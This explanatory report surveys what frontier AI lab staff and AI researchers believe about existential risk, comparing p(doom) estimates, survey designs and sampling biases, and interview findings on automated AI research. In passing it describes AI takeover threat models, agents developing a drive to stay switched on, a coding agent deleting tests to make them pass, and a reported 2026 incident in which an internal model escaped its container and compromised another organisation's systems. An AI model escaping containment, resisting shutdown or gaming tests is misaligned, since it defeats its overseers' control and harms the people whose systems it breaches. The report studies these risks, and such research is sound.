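# What staff at frontier AI companies think about existential risk and about public criticism of their work

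## The companies, their staff and the risk in question

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of their founders and chief executives, and some of their researchers, have said publicly that the technology could lead to human extinction, and the companies have continued to build more capable models. It is harder to find out what the thousands of other employees believe about that danger, and how they take criticism of their part in it, than to find out what their bosses say.

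EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. That total includes salespeople and other non-technical staff. People in the field usually distinguish two groups of technical staff. Safety staff work mainly to reduce harm from models, for example by building tests that catch a model lying, while capabilities staff work mainly to make models more capable, for example by getting more out of each training run.

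The line between safety and capabilities work is blurry. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic sorted its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new ways to train models to behave well) and "alignment science" (checking whether those ways work). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is hard to classify because it makes models both better behaved and easier to sell. People in AI safety have long argued over whether it was ever safety research, and Anthropic's position was that it was.

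### The vocabulary of the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Under the second half of this definition, an AI system that permanently took control of governments and armies would cause an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived. A catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover. If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe on the scale of a world war, but the world would probably rebuild.

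To explain why he separates existential risks from other catastrophes, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a far bigger one between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and killing the last 1% would prevent all the human history that could follow. Bostrom concludes that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is enormously valuable. Some lab employees reason this way. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so people can object to it without relying on the argument about future generations.

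The definition is not fully settled, so two colleagues who both call AI an existential risk may have different events in mind. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the proposed definitions and asks, among other things, whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A coding agent that deletes the tests when told to make them pass would be a small failure of alignment, and an easy one to spot. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic uses a chess analogy to explain why the problem could get harder. A grandmaster easily sees a novice's bad moves, but a novice can't see a grandmaster's, and people who supervise a system much more competent than themselves are in the novice's position.

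Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones. The fear is that it would move too fast for people to supervise. Anthropic already saw "the beginnings of this process" in 2023, in models that helped its researchers write code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. That figure covers sales and contracts as well as research, and employees still monitor the agents, so it measures how much the company relies on AI, not how close it is to runaway self-improvement. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the whole field might have to decide whether to slow down as it gets closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit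 that campaigns on AI risk, quotes that passage in its record of what each company says about extreme dangers.

A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published by Axios in September 2026, listed several of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has gone as high as 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger was estimating the chance of a definite event within a set period, while Amodei specified neither.

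Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gave three estimates in 2023 that show how much the wording matters: 20% that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, 22% for an AI takeover, and 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. A journalist could have accurately reported his p(doom) as either 20% or 46%. Christiano added that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but a passenger told that a plane had a 10% chance of crashing would get off.

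### How worry figured in the founding of the labs

Three of the five companies had founders who worried about AI before they had anything dangerous to sell.

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google later bought it. Shane Legg, one of its founders, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, he answered maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. According to TIME, Legg often brought up artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can) and its risks with people to "see how they react to it". Many found the subject "completely bonkers", but Legg thought being comfortable with it was "an important quality".

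The record for OpenAI is better because a lawsuit made private emails public. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by Internal Tech Emails, reprints the message, which is an early form of what critics and defenders now call the race argument. A month later Altman sent Musk a plan, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The plan would make safety "a first-class requirement" and give researchers a financial stake unconnected to what they built, which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict of interest.

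Private emails are usually better evidence of motive than press releases, but these were also a pitch to a rich man who had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" the year before. *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), the public announcement of the nonprofit that December, was milder. It did not mention beating Google, and it said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly".

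Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020. In a 2023 essay, they wrote that they expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and weren't confident it would go well. They justified building large models themselves by arguing that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems could not study them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, calls the company's position "peculiar" and its decision to build a potentially dangerous technology "a calculated bet".

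Meta and xAI fit the pattern less well. The Future of Life Institute found the strongest dissent about existential risk at Meta, where Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist, called such concerns "complete B.S." Mark Zuckerberg said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company getting very strong AI. The institute found that xAI's founder had a long record of warnings, but the company published nothing about extreme risks. These differences make it hard to generalize about what people at frontier labs believe, even without evidence from their employees.

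### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with a long list of signatories. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The table lists the best-known signatories from the labs and the posts they held.

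| Lab | Leaders who signed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman (chief executive), Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist), Mira Murati (chief technology officer), John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba (co-founders) |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (chief executive), Shane Legg (chief AGI scientist), Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president), Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah (co-founders) |
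| xAI | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu (co-founders) |
| Meta | No leaders at the time of publication |

The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy because the organisers wanted something short enough that experts could voice a severe worry without first agreeing on everything else. The heads of three leading labs were willing to put their names to the word "extinction", but their signatures don't show how likely they thought it was, what they wanted done about it, or what their employees thought.

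### Belief, policy and a job

People often confuse three things that a lab employee might tell them: the employee's belief about how likely disaster is, their view on what governments or the industry should do, and their decision about their own job.

Working at an AI company can be a poor guide to what someone believes about the risks. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about AI risk for a large funder, explains his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and supports efforts to make sure that none ever is. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He still took a job at Anthropic, to help design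 Claude's character, because he thought it might be the best way he could help.

People can also change their policy views without revealing whether their beliefs about the risk have changed. In 2023 Altman signed the extinction statement and urged the US Senate to license AI developers. Two years later he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute reads this as part of a shift towards optimism, and it may be right. But Altman could also have kept the same estimate of the danger and changed his mind about the remedy, or about what was good for OpenAI. We can't tell which from his testimony alone.

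### Why staff attitudes are hard to learn

Outsiders have no list of everyone who works at the frontier AI labs, so they can't draw a random sample of staff. They can only ask the employees they happen to reach.

Those employees aren't free to say everything, either. Confidentiality agreements cover much of what they know, and employers read what they post. Carlsmith had unusually good terms. Anthropic had to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely about other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He still showed his farewell post to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it, and he expected informal social pressure to shape what he wrote. A junior engineer without his public reputation may be less free to speak.

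The deeper problem is that people who answer surveys, sign open letters, join the companies or quit them differ from those who don't. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 staff are worried about extinction, and a researcher emails everyone. Half of the worried staff reply, because they want to talk about it, and so do a tenth of the rest. That makes 150 worried replies and 70 unworried ones, so the reported share of staff who fear extinction would be 68%, when the true share is 30%.

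A bigger survey would not help. At a lab ten times the size, the same reply rates would produce 1,500 replies from worried staff and 700 from the rest, which is still 68% worried. The distortion depends only on the ratio between the two reply rates, here five to one, which the researcher can't see. If worried staff were instead afraid of their employer, and the others were five times as likely to reply, the same 68% would come from a lab where about 91% are worried.

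Hiring and resignations similarly change the mix of views among staff. If conversations like Legg's influenced who came to DeepMind, its early staff were at ease with the idea of dangerous AI partly because people who found it absurd went elsewhere. If 100 of the 300 worried employees at the imaginary lab resigned, the worried share of its staff would drop from 30% to 22% even though nobody had changed their mind.

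Signatures are also an imperfect guide to what staff think, because a missing one doesn't necessarily mean opposition. When a commenter asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, he replied that he supported the right kind of prohibition but had hesitated over a clause about public support, and might still sign. The staff who speak most frankly may also be unrepresentative. Carlsmith's impression before he started at Anthropic was that he worried substantially more about misaligned AI than the typical person there.

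Six kinds of evidence overcome these obstacles to different degrees. Surveys can show how common an opinion is, as long as we know who received the questions and who didn't answer. Interviews can show how a person reasons and where that reasoning fails. Signed statements show what named employees will say in public while they still work for the company. Resignations can show what made a particular person leave and what that person felt able to say afterwards. Accounts of working life can show whether staff discuss extinction in everyday conversation or only in essays. Finally, we can compare what staff say about themselves with how they treat protesters at the office door and critics online.

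## Surveys of AI researchers, and the few that reached lab staff

The biggest surveys on this subject went to AI researchers in general, most of whom work at universities. They measure the views of the wider profession, and the answers depend a lot on the question asked. A few much smaller polls reached people closer to the frontier labs.

### What researchers write when nobody prompts them

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of them named existential risk, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026).

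The team emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had written AI papers posted since 2020 on a large preprint site. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The final analysis used 4,260 completed surveys, from 4.3% of the people invited, and 3,718 people wrote something in answer to the open question.

The researchers sorted those answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, fewer than the 5.1% who worried most about hype.

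The 3.4% figure probably understates how many people had this sort of danger in mind, because the team put similar answers in related categories. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable. Many people would call that an existential risk, but the team filed it under disempowerment. Another wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which the team filed under safety. Existential risk, disempowerment, safety, "advanced AI" and "alignment and control" add up to 12%. This is an upper limit, because one answer could be counted several times and some people who mentioned alignment may not have been thinking of extinction.

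Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% share was consistent between academia and industry. So company researchers don't seem to have extinction on their minds more often than academics do. But "industry" here means any company that employs someone who writes AI papers, and the team didn't separate out the frontier labs. Industry and government together made up only 23% of the sample. Company researchers were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much about AI, and to name hype as their own main worry (7% against 4%).

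### What they answer when asked for a probability

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). It emailed everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. It offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only vaguely. It got 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working email addresses.

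Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all respondents also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
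| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means were much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The median was 5% in both industry and academia.

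The 10% median is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the people who read the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the same gap had appeared in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The gap may arise because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture.

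In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning. If that effect is real and common, a typical answer of 5% is a poor guide to what someone would answer in a different format.

### The dispute over the design

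O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings. They note that the organisation that ran it focuses on existential risk. They also object to asking researchers for forecasts at all. In their view, this treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and gives them no way to frame the risk differently.

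Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He had been invited to take part but declined after reading the questions.

Enough refusals like Dietterich's would bias the results. Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, responds to this worry and others in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

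She points out that the invitation didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have decided whether to take part on that basis. Some could have guessed the topic from the organisers' names, and people could look at the first three pages of questions before answering any. But only about 15% of those who looked at questions left without answering. Of the people who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. She knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who used it gave such reasons.

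Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These people are unlikely to have filled in a long survey because they were passionate about AI risk, so an influx of worried activists can't explain the headline number.

The same fact also supports the critics. The survey's example of "very little" thought was being unable to remember thinking about the subject. If people like that also answer 5%, they may have made up the number on the spot because they were asked for one. Grace replies that anyone who meant a tiny probability would have typed 0% or 1%. That addresses the objection that people struggle to write down small numbers, but not the objection that some had no view until they were asked.

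Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave a higher median, 9%. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether thinking about AI risk makes people more worried or worried people think about it more.

Grace criticises the London survey in return. She puts its response rate at 4% and says it reports no effort to reduce or measure the bias from people who didn't reply. She also calls the choice of whom to invite opaque, although the 2026 paper explains how the team built its list. AI Impacts has the stronger case on sampling, because it got replies from a larger share of the people it contacted and compared respondents with non-respondents where it could. Women, for example, replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted.

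AI Impacts has a weaker case on what the 5% means. Grace concedes that the questions combine literal extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that respondents may have had outcomes other than extinction in mind. "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is therefore a misleading summary.

### How both results can be right

The findings of the two surveys are compatible. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also gave 1,345 of their respondents a list of eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. So a group of researchers whose median probability of extinction is 5% can also put false information first on a list of concerns, much as the London respondents ranked misuse and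 misinformation well above extinction.

The same person could easily give both answers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI eventually ends humanity, and is nearly certain that fake videos will distort the next election. If asked what worries her most, she might well name the videos, which would put her among the 97% in London. She would also be among the half of AI Impacts' respondents who gave extinction a probability of at least 5%.

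Her position is still odd. On Bostrom's reasoning, a 5% chance of losing the whole human future should far outweigh any worry about elections, and even someone who cared only about people now alive would find it alarming. Perhaps she discounts events that seem far away, thinks nobody can do anything about them, or doesn't really believe the 5% in the way she believes in the videos. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

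The London survey shows that few researchers consider extinction their main worry about AI. It can't show how many think extinction is possible, because it asked for only one worry. O'Donovan and colleagues go too far in inferring from the answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%).

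AI Impacts found that most researchers won't rule out extinction or something like it when asked directly, though that doesn't mean they are afraid of it. In another survey of AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, Bao and colleagues found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. A single measure of worry can't represent that view very well.

Both large surveys are also getting old. The London team published its survey in March 2026, but respondents answered it in mid-2024. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon". Researchers' opinions may have changed a lot since then.

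More recent surveys have asked experts to estimate the probability of other kinds of harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland had 272 experts rate 24 risks. The experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, while members of the public gave 35%. Those figures are far above 5% because the events are far less extreme. A cyberattack on a power grid, for example, could be a catastrophe without threatening humanity's survival. The higher figures therefore don't by themselves show that experts have become more alarmed.

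### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Of those who replied, two-thirds were academics and 16%, or at most 18 people, worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field was doing the study.

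The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Others saw advanced AI as more like an agent, which might develop a drive to preserve itself. People with the tool view also preferred to reach artificial general intelligence sooner than the second group did.

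Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. On the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry respondents 3.57. The large gap between safety researchers and the other two groups partly reflects how each group came to take the survey. Academics and industry respondents were close enough that a few different participants could have reversed their order. Industry respondents were the least inclined to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, so they weren't simply hostile to such work.

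Respondents agreed with each other more than the clusters suggest. About 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% of the sample also agreed that such risks are overstated, so many of the 77% must have meant a weaker concern than the safety researchers did.

Field suspects that sceptics often don't know the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity with the idea accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers.

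In a small experiment, Field also had each respondent read one of four texts and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings about AI or technology in general, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Field found that the warnings had no clear effect. A short passage may be too little to change anyone's mind, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. Still, the result fits better with respondents having two settled ways of thinking about AI than with sceptics simply not having met the arguments, since in that case reading one should have moved them.

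Capabilities staff and safety staff at the labs might have read the same papers and still disagree. Tick-box surveys can't record the reasoning behind their views. Interviews, such as those in one study with 25 researchers, are better suited to that.

### Polls closer to the labs

No representative poll of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has come to light. The companies could run one, and some may have done so privately. The public evidence comes from small groups of people, most of whom already worked on AI risk.

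Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, ran one of these polls in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021).

Bensinger tried to reach staff at two frontier labs, OpenAI and DeepMind. A contact at OpenAI posted the survey in an internal chat channel with 85 members and asked people to reply only if they worked on long-term AI topics. Bensinger also wrote directly to people who had recently left OpenAI. A contact at DeepMind was supposed to pass the survey on. The other invitations went to MIRI, two university research centres and Open Philanthropy, a funder. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, but only 27 of the 44 respondents said where they worked.

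Bensinger asked how likely it was that too little technical safety research by humanity would make the future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%. Both medians are far higher than AI Impacts', but Bensinger's questions are also broader. One respondent complained that a future much better than the present would still count as a loss if it could have been drastically better.

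The poll is small enough to show exactly how much missing replies could skew its results. The question about safety research can be treated as yes/no, with "yes" meaning a probability of 20% or more. Since the median was 20%, at least 22 of the 44 respondents said yes. The calculation here assumes that exactly 22 did, which is half.

That leaves 73 people who never replied. The true share for the whole group could be anywhere from 19% (22 of 117), if all of them would have said no, to 81% (95 of 117), if all of them would have said yes. Without some assumption about those 73 people, we can't say whether this was the view of a small minority or a large majority.

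The range is 62 percentage points wide because 62% of the group didn't reply, and it would be just as wide whatever the 44 who replied had answered. The range for AI Impacts is wider still, because 85% didn't reply. About 58% of its respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but the share among everyone it contacted could be anything from 9% to 94%.

The ends of those ranges are implausible, since they require everyone who didn't reply to think alike. But saying "half of AI safety researchers" on the basis of Bensinger's poll assumes that the 73 people who didn't reply were just like the 44 who did. If only a quarter of the 73 would have said yes, the share for the whole group drops to about 34%. Bensinger checked for one kind of bias and found that his own colleagues were slightly overrepresented, making up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of those who named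 an employer.

In April 2023 Conjecture, a start-up founded to work on alignment, polled its own employees and got 23 answers. One question matched AI Impacts' question about human inability to control AI almost word for word. The median answer was 10% among published AI researchers and 70% among Conjecture's staff. The wording was too similar to explain a gap that large. When Conjecture's question also covered deliberate misuse and other causes, the staff median rose to 80%. The company attracted people who already thought the danger was extreme, so we can infer little from its results about staff at OpenAI or Meta.

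The most recent of these polls dates from February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean was 34% and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some attendees may well work at frontier labs, but the organisers published no breakdown by employer. They also warned that people who work on existential risk have usually already concluded that it deserves their attention.

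Some surveys collect views on policy rather than estimates of existential risk. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts about safety practices for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The closest thing to a public poll inside a frontier lab covers eight people at DeepMind. In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which records how far these colleagues agreed with each of 43 arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that advanced AI would kill everyone. DeepMind's two alignment teams had about 20 to 25 full-time staff between them around that time, so the eight were a substantial share. They stressed that they didn't speak for the company, or even for its other safety researchers.

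The eight largely agreed that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over, and that some problems might show up only in situations that were already dangerous. But they mostly rejected Yudkowsky's claim that survival depends on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step by a small group to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. They also disagreed with his view that lacking the kind of plan he had in mind was fatal.

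They were split on whether the world could cooperate to avoid building artificial general intelligence. One thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation between Western labs seemed feasible and might gain time. Krakovna later said she expected the overall pattern of agreement still to hold, or to have shifted a little towards disagreement, but she hadn't repeated the exercise.

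The DeepMind team also found that people often agreed with an argument as stated but not with what it was supposed to imply about the danger. The team's single rating couldn't capture both judgments. Even a full set of answers from every lab would need careful reading for the same reason.

Without proper polls, people rely on insiders' impressions of their colleagues. For instance, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports Samuel Marks of Anthropic as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He may be right, but insiders can misjudge even people they know well. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations would give a closely related kind of failure more than a 10% chance. When he later asked, 11 of the 19 respondents he could compare with his prediction (58%)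 did so.

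## What researchers say in interviews

Severin Field followed his survey of disagreement among experts with much longer conversations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who had left them. These eleven are too few to represent the thousands who work at these companies, but they explained their reasoning in more detail than a poll allows.

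The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They were mainly about what happens if AI takes over the work of the people who build it. Some researchers expect recursive self-improvement to speed up until it no longer needs people, which they call an "intelligence explosion". The study shows how lab staff think about this one route to disaster, but it provides little evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because the interviewers didn't ask anyone for a p(doom).

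### Who took part

Field and his colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed (14%). They found seven of the 25 by searching the academic literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants.

The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which probably added some dissenting views. But most of these recruitment methods led to people who had already thought about AI that improves AI, so an engineer at OpenAI who never thinks about the subject was unlikely to be invited.

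The eleven current and former lab employees were all research scientists. Their employers included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the authors don't say how many worked at each company or how many worked on safety rather than capabilities. Of the nine academics, three were professors, one was a postdoctoral fellow and five were PhD students. The remaining five participants worked at other technology companies or nonprofits. Because most of the academics were students, any contrast between labs and academia in this study is partly a contrast between employed scientists and students.

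Participants spoke anonymously and could review their quotations before publication. Lab staff could therefore speak more freely than in a signed essay, though an employer might still recognise someone by a distinctive opinion.

Field read the transcripts and labelled the ideas that kept coming up, a common method in interview research. When he and his colleagues report that a concern occurred in six transcripts, six of the 25 interviewees raised it, and the other 19 might have agreed if asked.

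### Automating their own jobs

Seventeen participants described roughly the same future. First, AI tools speed up programming while people still direct the work. Then AI systems handle whole pieces of a research project while people choose the goals. Finally, they run complete research cycles on their own. A professor predicted that at that point "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people from the process.

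A lab researcher explained why this might happen quickly. An AI system has to reach certain thresholds before it can improve itself, including the ability to judge its own answers. Until then, a person must check each result, so research can go only as fast as people can check. Once the system can tell a good answer from a bad one, it can try many ideas and keep the best without waiting for anyone.

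The same researcher estimated a date for this using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Participants said 2025 systems could complete tasks of one or two hours. The researcher estimated that five more doublings would bring this to 40 hours, and assumed a doubling every four months. That would take 20 months, which points to the spring of 2027.

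Others doubted that the last stage would follow so smoothly. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Even experienced scientists struggle to pick out those few in advance, so it is hard to produce training data that would teach a model to do it. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, although some of them thought engineers could overcome it.

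Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 transcripts contain some scepticism about explosive growth. Field (2026) explains in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on the interviews, that participants accepted that AI can help to improve AI but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process.

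The study's best-known result is that 20 of the 25 participants (80%) named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted 14 (56%) who considered it a serious or primary risk, based on the study's own chart of how highly each participant ranked it. Field and colleagues don't reconcile the two counts.

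The study's recruitment and interview format also raise the number. Field and colleagues mostly recruited people interested in self-improving AI, talked with them about it at length, and then asked how worried they were about it compared with other AI risks. By contrast, few researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk unprompted.

The reasons are more informative than the count.

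| Concern about automated AI research | Transcripts (of 25) |
|---|---|
| It makes every other AI risk worse | 18 |
| AI develops faster than people can understand or control it | 17 |
| Whoever gets there first gains lasting power over everyone else | 6 |
| Researchers and other workers lose their jobs or their relevance | 6 |
| Commercial pressure leads companies to use it before it is safe | 3 |

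The most common concern was recursive self-improvement rather than a particular catastrophe. One lab researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry", because it would improve every capability at once, including the dangerous ones. A nonprofit researcher said, "It just speeds up other threat models." People who named this concern might have feared engineered pathogens, a coup or a loss of control over AI, and did not necessarily have extinction in mind.

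### Secrecy at the companies

The interviewers also asked whether labs would sell AI systems that can do AI research or keep them for themselves. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected the labs to keep them, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or on how governments responded.

The argument for keeping AI systems in-house is economic. A lab has a limited number of chips, and chips that answer customers' questions can't run experiments. A former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, the lab would gain more by using the system itself than by renting it out, and it would avoid giving rivals the same advantage.

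A start-up founder thought people overrate this possibility. The founder argued that labs need to raise enormous sums every year and that investors want to see growing revenue. Field and colleagues found that participants who expected secrecy were more likely to worry about a lack of outside scrutiny.

Much of what researchers discussed in the interviews has since stopped being hypothetical. Bodkin and colleagues note that by August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that AI can't yet design its own successor without people, but warns that this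 could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Secrecy also became a practical problem in July 2026 when, according to Field, a model that OpenAI was using only internally broke out of its container, the closed environment meant to hold it, and compromised another organisation's systems. Some of the 25 may have changed their minds since then, in either direction. The doubts about whether AI can have good ideas, in particular, were based on the models of 2025.

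### The gap between labs and universities

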